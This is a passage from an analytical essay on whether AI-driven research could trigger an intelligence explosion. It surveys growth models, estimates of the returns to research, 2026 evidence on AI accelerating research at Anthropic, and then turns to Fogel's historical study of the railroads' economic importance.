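With *C* held constant, this is the growth equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β, so *r* exceeds 1 and growth explodes exactly when λ is greater than β. Every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but it also makes the next doubling 2^β times harder. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, research speeds up 1.41 times while the difficulty rises 1.23 times, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before.

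This derivation covers only the number of AI researchers, not any gains in their intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound on what might happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, worked out a similar model ten years before Jones's paper. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years through the work of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, he reasoned, the halving time would fall to two years.

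In Solomonoff's equations, the time to reach infinity depends on the yearly budget for machines. It is about four and a half years if the budget could buy, at the starting price, the equal of the whole human computer science community each year. With a tenth of that budget it is 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, so a hundredfold cut in the budget lengthens the time less than fivefold. Solomonoff did not take the infinite value literally, but he thought a hundredfold larger scientific community was very likely within the 11 years. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, aircraft, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

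Later writers simplified the model. In Ord's version, it takes two years of research to double the speed of computers. When the researchers are programs running on those computers, each doubling of speed also doubles the pace of their work, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. In this model, infinitely many doublings occur within four years.

If each doubling requires more work than the last, the explosion is delayed or doesn't happen. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. The researchers are twice as fast each time, so each round takes three-quarters as long as the previous one: 2 years, then 1.5, then 1.125, and so on. The rounds add up to 8 years, so the explosion happens four years later than it would if the work stayed constant. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the added speed and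 difficulty cancel, every round takes two years, and there is no explosion.

In Jones's terms, λ is 1 here, and the work needed for each doubling rises by a factor of 2^β. If the work rises 1.5-fold each time, β is about 0.58 and *r* is about 1.42. If it rises twofold, β and *r* are both 1.

If instead no round can take less than three months, the doublings speed up for three and a half years and then continue at four a year, which is 16-fold growth a year. The table shows when each doubling is complete, in years.

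| Doublings completed | Same work each time | 1.5 times the work | Twice the work | Same work, no round under 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.1 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 7.5 | 20 | 5.25 |
| 20 | 3.999996 | 7.97 | 40 | 7.75 |
| Infinitely many | 4 | 8 | never | never |

The three-month floor rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but progress would still be fast. Conventional circuits have room for about 13 more doublings in efficiency, which would take six years instead of decades.

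### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every small gain in ability helped immediately. In practice, a new model has to go through design, training and testing, and a new chip needs a factory, before either can contribute. Ord calls the time for one full round of this feedback loop the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

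If the generation time has any lower limit above zero, ability cannot become infinite by any given date, however large the gain in each round. Only a finite number of rounds fit before that date, and each adds a finite amount. The continuous equation with *r* = 2 reaches infinity at a finite date, but rounds of fixed length that follow the same rule, each adding *A*² to *A*, never do.

Ord proves that, in the general case, ability reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and their gains add up to infinity. He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition because it lets infinitely many steps happen in a finite period, as in Zeno's paradoxes.

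Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time only if their lengths have a finite sum, and shrinking lengths don't guarantee that. Suppose the rounds take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter, and so on. About 12,400 rounds would be complete after ten years, but the sum of these fractions grows without limit, so the number of completed rounds is finite at every date. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years.

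One of Ord's comparisons shows how little the size of the gains matters. In one loop, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*, which soon gives numbers far too large to write out. In another, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. *A* reaches infinity in a finite time only in the second loop.

Rising growth rates are not a sign that infinite growth is coming. If an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would eventually outgrow any exponential but still be finite at every date. Ord therefore regards this kind of growth as the normal outcome of an explosive feedback loop.

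The length of each round of improvement depends on what is being improved. Ord's examples range from decades, for inventing a successor to the present method of printing chips, through months, for designing a better way to train a model, to seconds, for rewriting the software that wraps around a model. A model that rewrites only its own wrapper can repeat the round very quickly, but the gains would probably soon run out. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can be made arbitrarily short.

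### Four phases and six ceilings

Ord describes a plausible explosion in phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, research speeds up towards machine pace and generations get shorter, so the growth rate rises and growth is faster than exponential. Once generations are about as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, ability approaches some ceiling and growth slows, so the whole curve is an S-curve. The equations of explosive growth would fit only the phase in which generations are getting shorter.

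The ceiling could be well below the best that nature allows. Ord lists six possible limits:

- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it early.
- Its training data may lack information on many subjects, especially knowledge that people rarely put into words.
- Neural networks, the kind of program behind present AI, may fall far short of the best possible method.
- Silicon chips may fall far short of the best possible hardware.
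- Intelligence may depend on the total amount of matter and energy available, and the solar system has only one star.
- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could neither win a hopeless game nor predict a chaotic system far ahead.

So two explosions could end at very different levels. Writers who assume the result would be almost all-knowing are assuming that the process passes five of these limits and stops only at the last.

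Growth that never becomes explosive could also be disruptive. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress. Ord thinks this would be enough to create many of the dangers people associate with explosive growth.

### More AI researchers or better ones

Jones's equation adds all research labour into one number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the equation therefore implies some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, though few people who work in AI would believe this.

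Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, divides AI research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. He holds computing power and the number of human researchers constant, and asks whether better software alone could make progress accelerate.

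Efficiency alone can't do it, because the tasks that only humans can do become the bottleneck. When the share of tasks that AI can do is α, unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can make up for another. With 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the maximum is about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks and about 370-fold if it can do 90%.

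Making AI more capable without adding computing power also fails to set off runaway growth, but for a different reason. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough computing power for AI to do the work of 9,000 more. However many tasks the AI learns to do, the company can never do more research than 10,000 people would, because it is spreading the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

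An explosion therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. If efficiency rises in step with the level of technology, the efficiency condition reduces to λ > β, as in the simpler model. The capability condition requires the share of tasks only humans can do to shrink quickly enough. AI never has to take over all of them, which makes the model more realistic than those that start from full automation. In Tadepalli's simulations, based on recent AI progress, the odds that both conditions hold are close to even.

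His model covers only the computing power needed to run AI researchers, not what they would need for experiments and for training new models. It also treats feedback as continuous. Under these two assumptions, ability in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord's theorem rules this out for any loop whose rounds have a minimum length.

### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

Thorstad argues that explosive growth is possible but that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect it. Even exponential growth is a strong assumption, and it can be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. A singularity would require much faster growth that lasts until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Like Williams, he thinks such a large claim needs unusually strong evidence.

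It is reasonable to ask for strong evidence, but growth by orders of magnitude doesn't have to last as long as the phrase may suggest. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, and chip density has doubled more than twenty times since the early 1970s.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

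*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that hiring AI researchers would not solve this problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject, not the researchers.

He also expects bottlenecks. If a program spends a tenth of its time on steps that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times faster. A round of AI improvement may likewise include mining materials, building factories and generating power, and a single step that nobody can speed up would slow the whole process.

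Thorstad then turns to the best-known model of a fast explosion, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In this model, the speed of improvement equals "optimization power", the amount of skilled design work, divided by "recalcitrance", the amount of such work needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposes that a system has doubled in intelligence every 18 months under constant human effort. This requires each unit to get easier to add as the system improves, so he sets recalcitrance to 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's intelligence.

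The system then starts to contribute design work in proportion to *I*. If it begins by doing as much as its human designers, who carry on working, the equation is

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*(1 + *I*)

Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 and becomes infinite at 18.

Thorstad objects that history supports neither assumption. Computing hardware doubled at roughly that pace, but intelligence grew much more slowly. The effort also was not constant, since chip research took 18 times as many people by the end of the period.

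His point about intelligence is a serious problem for the model, but his point about effort matters much less than it seems. A doubling of chip density in 2014 took 18 times as many researchers as one in 1971, but it added about two million times as much density. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense, the effort per unit added, therefore fell enormously. If we put the 18-fold rise into Bostrom's model and keep everything else the same, *r* drops from 2 to about 1.8, and the explosion still happens.

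### Do diminishing returns prevent an explosion?

Diminishing returns slow an explosion, but they prevent it only if difficulty rises faster than research ability. Thorstad correctly notes that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement, but research ability also compounds over those cycles. In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the research by Bloom and colleagues compares the increase in researchers with about 25 doublings in chip density, a 32-million-fold gain, and questions why anyone would expect the research effort to stay the same.

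Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so the 18-fold rise in the work needed comes to roughly 14% per doubling. If twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, that rise moves the explosion in Solomonoff's example from year 4 to about year 4.7, and the work would have to double each time before the explosion disappeared. If doubling the workforce speeds up research by only a third, the 14% rise moves the date to about year 10.

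So the evidence from chips that critics cite most often does not show that a self-improvement loop would die out. But the calculation rests on the doubtful assumption that better chips require only research labour. Each generation has also needed new factories, which now cost billions of dollars.

Suppose that research takes nine-tenths of the first two-year round and that the remaining tenth, about ten weeks, is construction that research cannot shorten. Density can then double at most five times a year. If construction takes half of the first round, no later round can be shorter than a year, and growth never exceeds twice its old pace. These bottlenecks are a far greater obstacle to runaway growth in hardware than the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. They matter less for software, where a round needs no new factory, although training and experiments still take time.

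The calculation also counts researchers without accounting for their ability. Denser chips can run more copies of an AI system, which avoids Thorstad's point that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, but extra copies can't do tasks that the system can't do at all.

Finally, past difficulty is an uncertain guide to future difficulty. Thorstad criticised Chalmers for generalising from one moment in the history of computing, and the same criticism applies to optimists and sceptics who predict the future of AI software from four decades of chip research. The work needed for each doubling could rise much more steeply as a technology nears one of the ceilings.

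Ord gives a mathematical reason why measurements can't settle the matter completely. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the loop's whole course, and slow progress at one stage can give way to much faster progress later, or the reverse. He therefore considers an *r* above 1 over some range limited evidence for an explosion, and an *r* below 1 limited evidence against it. He would also want to know whether *r* is rising or falling, and how far and how quickly developers can shorten the generation time. He suggests governments might require the leading AI companies to report theirs.

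## What does AI research show so far about runaway growth?

AI now speeds up AI research, but nobody has shown that this effect is strong enough to cause runaway growth. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as in the two years before. Whether that acceleration can sustain itself depends on the returns to research. Most estimates of these returns are close to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, with ranges that include values above and below it.

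### Progress inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR, the evaluation group that measures time horizons, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had spent 11 weeks interviewing Anthropic employees and studying the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

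The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of it. If that guess is right, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times its old level, and AI made research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

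Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual speed-ups don't translate directly into the same speed-up for the whole company.

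The finding that progress has accelerated depends on models that outsiders cannot examine. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer, unreleased models.

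METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the 80% figure.

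METR's own researchers disagreed on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. They saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but they had little confidence in that conclusion. Their understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the evaluation.

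Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which the company meets if it either observes such an acceleration or expects one. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from reading the assessment, that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic has the most data, but its statement is a forecast, so it adds little evidence that a dramatic acceleration has already happened.

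Even a confirmed doubling would not show that growth is running away. If AI gave every researcher a fixed boost, progress would speed up once and then continue at the higher rate. For an explosion, the boost has to keep growing without outside help such as more staff and computing power, which AI companies have kept adding. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion requires, although newer systems are probably approaching it. The 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

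### How much faster do researchers work?

METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes what was until recently the best experiment on whether AI speeds up software developers. In this randomised trial, experienced developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. That result applies to the AI of early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably do speed developers up, but that the trial method had become unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

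People's own estimates of their speed, even when correct, also don't measure the value of their work. METR (2026) distinguished the two in a survey published in May. Somebody who makes twenty charts in the time one used to take is twenty times as fast at making charts, but nineteen of them may not have been worth making. In the same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

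Counting output avoids the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026) published a note in July arguing that this implies researchers had become more than twice as productive, though some at METR disagreed. A standard economics formula weights each kind of work by the share of time it used to take, applied as an exponent. If coding took half of a researcher's time, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the total output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI systems use twice as many lines for the same job, the estimate falls to 2.

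Other figures measure how much of the work AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic says that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, and 26% by August. OpenAI measured 3.1 working days of AI agent activity for each human working day in mid-August, though Li and colleagues, who cite the figure, warn that growth in computing power also affects it. Neither figure measures how much faster the models improved as a result, because an agent can spend three days on work that a researcher would have skipped.

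### Measuring the returns to research

Runaway growth depends on whether research ability grows faster than ideas get harder to find, which in the growth equation means λ greater than β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this measurable in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) by using the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort so far, which equals λ/β. If AI does all the research with no extra computing power, progress accelerates when this ratio is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

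Researchers estimate the ratio by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In a simple example from Tadepalli, whose model separates efficiency from capability, the computing power needed to do a fixed task has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at the leading companies has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale those rates are 0.92 and 0.86, for a ratio of 1.07.

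Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates, including those by Eth and Davidson, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several areas of AI software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
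| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Running AI on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central values are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values at which the loop would die out. The measurements also share weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill estimate research effort from the number of people who have published papers in a field, so defining the field too narrowly or too broadly changes their result.

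A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly in the same years. The transformer, the design behind present language models, improves large models far more than small ones, so some of the apparent gains in software depended on more computing power. The ratio would be lower if computing power were fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, and including them would raise the ratio.

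Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Software efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months. They calculate that if AI took over all the research, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 looks too high, because duplicated work should keep λ at or below 1. If λ and β were both half as large, their ratio and the conclusion about whether an explosion occurs would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

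Tadepalli's model adds a second condition, on capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Using the lengths of the tasks in METR's test as a guide to research work in general, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still required humans. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, well above 1. But the data on long tasks are thin, because METR (2026) timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

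An explosion occurs in about half of Tadepalli's simulations, which vary each input over the range that published studies support. That share is therefore not the probability of an explosion in reality. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of the fastest fifth.

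### Can more researchers make up for fixed computing power?

All these estimates assume that enough AI researchers could keep progress going without more computers. There could be many of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, per day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a day. Once AI works at expert level for the same running cost, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, though the number could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million. But these AI researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas on AI models.

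Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. At 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power, so extra researchers achieve nothing without more of it. Above 1, either input can largely stand in for the other. Suppose a company spends half its research budget on people and half on computing for experiments, then gains a thousand times as many researchers but no extra computing. With an elasticity of 2, its research output rises about 270-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output only doubles, and adding even more researchers would not raise it further.

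Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies divided their spending between computing and researchers as the price of computing changed relative to researchers' pay. If companies buy much more of one input when it gets cheaper relative to the other, the two are good substitutes.

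Their baseline specification counted all the computing power available for research. Computing had become far cheaper and companies were using far more of it per researcher, so the estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers was well above 1. The alternative specification counted how many experiments a company could afford at nearly the size of the largest current models. Each of these experiments had become more expensive, because the largest models had grown faster than computing had become cheaper. Companies still did not switch from experiments to researchers, so the elasticity was close to 0.

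The disagreement is over what counts as a useful experiment. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, the baseline is the better guide, and a software explosion remains possible. If they must test ideas at nearly full size, computing power limits progress. More efficient software would not help by itself, because it reduces the computing power an experiment needs but makes the largest models more powerful in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Developers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, but some methods work only at scale. Both specifications use spending records from a decade when people did nearly all the research, so they provide only weak evidence about laboratories with millions of AI researchers.

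### The sceptics

Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, argued in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. The blog Noahpinion, which published his essay, later summarised his four reasons. OpenAI's own data showed that AI could automate only short stretches of the research process. Diminishing returns would mean that each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the last. Progress would also need exponentially more computing power and money. There was no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

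METR's assessment, two months later, is evidence against the last point, at least for one company and its unreleased models. The point about short tasks was a fair description of September but a weak forecast. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. They also note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve.

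Naam's remaining points are stronger. Everyone who models the loop accepts diminishing returns, and the estimates above already include them. But those estimates assume that extra researchers can replace the money and machines that past progress needed, and Naam's argument about rising inputs directly challenges that assumption.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas used spending data to show that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes runaway growth less likely.

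The rising price applies to reaching a new level of ability, so it does not settle whether runaway growth is possible. The price of running a model at a level already reached has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. That helps the feedback loop, because the same money can run more AI systems that do research. Still, much of the rising bill at the frontier is for computers, which those systems cannot produce through research alone.

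### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason was AI's progress in mathematics, where it had gone in three years from unreliable addition to solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

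Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at. Both advance largely through persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields, and in both a machine can check the result and learn from thousands of attempts. Current systems work at about ten times human speed, so an automated researcher running day and night would do about 50 times as much work per week as a human one.

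The comparison is weakest on checking, which matters most. A computer can check a finished proof for very little money, but checking an idea for training models requires training a model, and results from a small model may not hold for larger ones. Doing fifty times as much thinking per week does not shorten a three-month training run. Patel's automated researchers could transform the field quickly if Whitfill and Wu's baseline is right, but most of them would be waiting for computers if the alternative is right.

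Ege Erdil, who led the chess estimate in the table, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil had argued in 2025 that the need for computing power in experiments would hold back a loop that improves only software. But Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The central dates of the two forecasts are about a decade apart, but neither forecast rules out an early explosion.

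### How long would it take to notice?

An explosion might already be under way without anyone being able to tell. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an ideal observer must see to recognise an acceleration, and how much time the observer would then have left. They assume that AI does all the research, that software initially doubles every four and a half months, and that λ and β have Chan and colleagues' central values. The observer accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction.

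| Each improvement makes the software better by | Improvements needed | Months until the observer can tell | Average months left before the equation gives infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer recognises the explosion with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small steps. If it comes in doublings, the software is already 512 times better by the time the observer recognises the explosion, and less than two months remain. Larger steps also make the date harder to predict. In nine cases out of ten, the infinite value is reached after 15.5 to 17.9 months with steps of 1%, compared with 9.7 to 31.9 months with doublings.

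An observer who did not know the old rate of progress would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements to detect an acceleration. Without a minimum strength of acceleration to look for, no fixed number of improvements would be reliable, because a slight enough acceleration looks the same as none.

In practice, observers cannot count the improvements. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which its staff grouped into 372 families, and a day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. In AI research, outsiders mostly see finished models, each combining an unknown number of ideas.

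Uncertainty about the returns to research makes the timing much less certain. Li and colleagues also let the returns vary over one of Ho and Whitfill's published ranges, from 0.73 to 2.09. The loop is then explosive in 74% of cases. In those cases, the median wait is 17 months after full automation, but 15% take more than five years and 7% more than ten. These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts, but they do show that several years without visible acceleration would be weak evidence that none was coming.

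### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence for a runaway loop would be progress that kept accelerating over several generations of models while staff and computing power grew no faster than before. A one-time doubling of the pace would be much weaker evidence, as would a rising share of AI-written code. Shorter rounds of improvement would also be evidence. The longest training runs now take three months or more, and Li and colleagues calculate that with a fixed three-month delay, the number of doublings completed would double about every six months.

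If, instead, the pace settled at about twice its old level while AI took over more of the research, that would suggest that the remaining human tasks or the supply of computers set the limit. A pace that fell whenever a company's computing power grew more slowly would suggest the same. Observers should watch the rate of progress as well as the level, because von Foerster's population forecast still looked accurate for nearly twenty years after the growth rate had dropped below the rate his curve implied.

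A slowdown could soon become harder to interpret, however. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow the pace of improvement, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. If they do, a falling rate of improvement may reflect their decision rather than the difficulty of the research.

Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers, which would allow much better estimates of the returns. But spending records alone might not resolve Whitfill and Wu's disagreement, because companies choose their own mix of people and computers. A company could test this directly by giving similar research teams the same computing budget for experiments but very different numbers of AI researchers, and comparing how much each team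 improved the models.

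## Has a single technology ever driven human progress?

Even if AI research kept accelerating itself, the singularity argument would still depend on one technology driving most later progress. As far as economic historians can measure, no invention has done that. Steam, electricity and computers each supplied a good part of economic growth for a few decades, but only after long delays and alongside thousands of other inventions. We can infer less from this history about a machine that can itself invent.

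### The case for railroads

Railroads are the candidate historians have studied most. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the economic historian W. W. Rostow argued that economies "take off" into self-sustained growth when a few leading industries pull the others along. He dated the American take-off to 1843–1860 and thought railroads played the decisive part, because they widened markets, opened up exports and bought coal, iron and machinery. Freight figures seemed to strongly support this view. American boats carried six times as much freight as the railroads in the early 1850s, but by 1889 the railroads carried five times as much as the boats.

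Robert Fogel, who later won a Nobel prize for work of this kind, began his research expecting to confirm Rostow's view, but came to call it the "axiom of indispensability" because historians had assumed it without testing it. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, explained why the railroads' success in taking traffic from boats proved so little. If a Chicago merchant makes nine cents' profit on a bushel of wheat, and the railroad moves the bushel for two cents less than a boat, his profit rises by 22% when he switches. He and every other merchant therefore switch at once, yet the whole country saves only about $3.3 million a year on its long-distance wheat.

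### Fogel's canals and wagons

To find out how much railroads were worth, Fogel compared the actual cost of moving freight in 1890 with the cost of moving the same goods between the same places without them. He called the difference the social saving:

social saving = (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *Q*₁

Here *P*₀ is the price with the old technology, *P*₁ the price with the new one, and *Q*₁ the quantity people buy once they have the new one. If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

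That figure is usually too high, because some of those people would not have paid $10. If only 600,000 of them would have, and demand falls in a straight line, the real benefit is $1.6 million. The gap widens as the price falls further. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, calculates that when a price falls to a tenth and people spend the same total as before, the true benefit is only 26% of the social saving. The overestimate suited Fogel's purpose, because if even an inflated social saving was small, the technology could hardly be indispensable.

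He started with the trade in grain and meat from the Midwest to the East and South. Moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than one cent by rail. If wagons had been the only alternative to railroads, this trade would have cost about $4 billion more, over a third of the country's $12 billion gross national product. But all the big Midwestern markets lay on navigable water, and boat rates per mile were lower than rail rates. On freight charges alone, shipping everything by water would have been $38 million cheaper than shipping it by rail.

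Fogel then added the costs that those charges left out:

| Cost of doing without railroads | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Difference in freight charges | −38 |
| Lost cargo | 6 |
| Moving goods between vessels | 16 |
| Larger stocks, because boats were slow and routes closed for five months a year | 48 |
| Wagons to towns away from the water | 20 |
| Canals and channels that taxpayers had paid for | 18 |
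| Social saving | 70 |

That is about 0.6% of GNP. Even if the railroads had carried this freight for nothing, the saving would have been only 1.3%.

In his 1964 book Fogel added short hauls from farms, where the railroad's real rival was the wagon. He worked from detailed maps to plan 37 canals, 5,000 miles in all, that would have been worth digging in a country without railroads. His upper limit for all freight, leaving out passengers, was 4.7% of GNP. Fogel reckoned that 1% of national income was worth about three months of growth, so without railroads the American economy of 1890 would have been little more than a year behind. (In a review essay on the book, Lance Davis gives the delay as three months, but that matches only the long-distance farm trade.)

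Fogel also tested Rostow's claim that railroads created the demand for heavy industry. According to Davis, railroads accounted for 17% of the growth in iron output, less than 5% of the growth in coal and less than 3% of the growth in all manufacturing. Douglass North had noticed that in 1860 the makers of iron stoves added as much value as the makers of rails.

### How far off was he?

In a 1965 study, Albert Fishlow put the social saving for 1890 at about twice Fogel's figure. He also found that the great trunk lines accounted for only 8% of the saving because most of them ran where canals already did, while the lines that saved the most replaced wagons.

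Peter McClelland objected in 1968 that Fogel had used prices where he needed costs. A fall in price without a fall in cost only moves money from carriers to their customers. Fogel had also assumed that canals could carry far more traffic at the same cost per ton, which nobody could check because people had stopped improving canals decades earlier.

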